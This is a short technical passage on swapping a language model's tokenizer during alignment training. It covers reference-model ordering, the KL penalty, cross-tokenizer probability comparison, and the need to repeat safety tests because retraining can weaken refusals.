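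The safest order is to change the tokenizer, continue pretraining until the model has learned the new entries, fine-tune it, and then freeze a copy as the reference. The KL between the policy and the reference is then zero when alignment training starts. Preference pairs and prompts are text, so developers can reuse them, but they have to recompute any stored log-probabilities and token limits. With a modular tokenizer, the policy and the reference need the same active vocabularies, since each model spreads its probability over the active entries.

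A developer who must keep the old reference model can instead compare the probabilities that the two models assign to the whole answer, each using its own tokenizer. This gives one log-ratio per answer, but it doesn't give the matching terms that a token-by-token penalty needs unless the software aligns stretches of text, as *SimCT* does. The divergence would also start above zero, because retraining with a new tokenizer changes the model's probabilities.

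Changing the tokenizer of an already aligned model could also weaken its refusals, because the model has to train on ordinary text to learn the new tokens. The tests in *MUTANT* measured knowledge and language skills, not safety. Developers would have to repeat the safety tests in every language and probably some of the alignment training.
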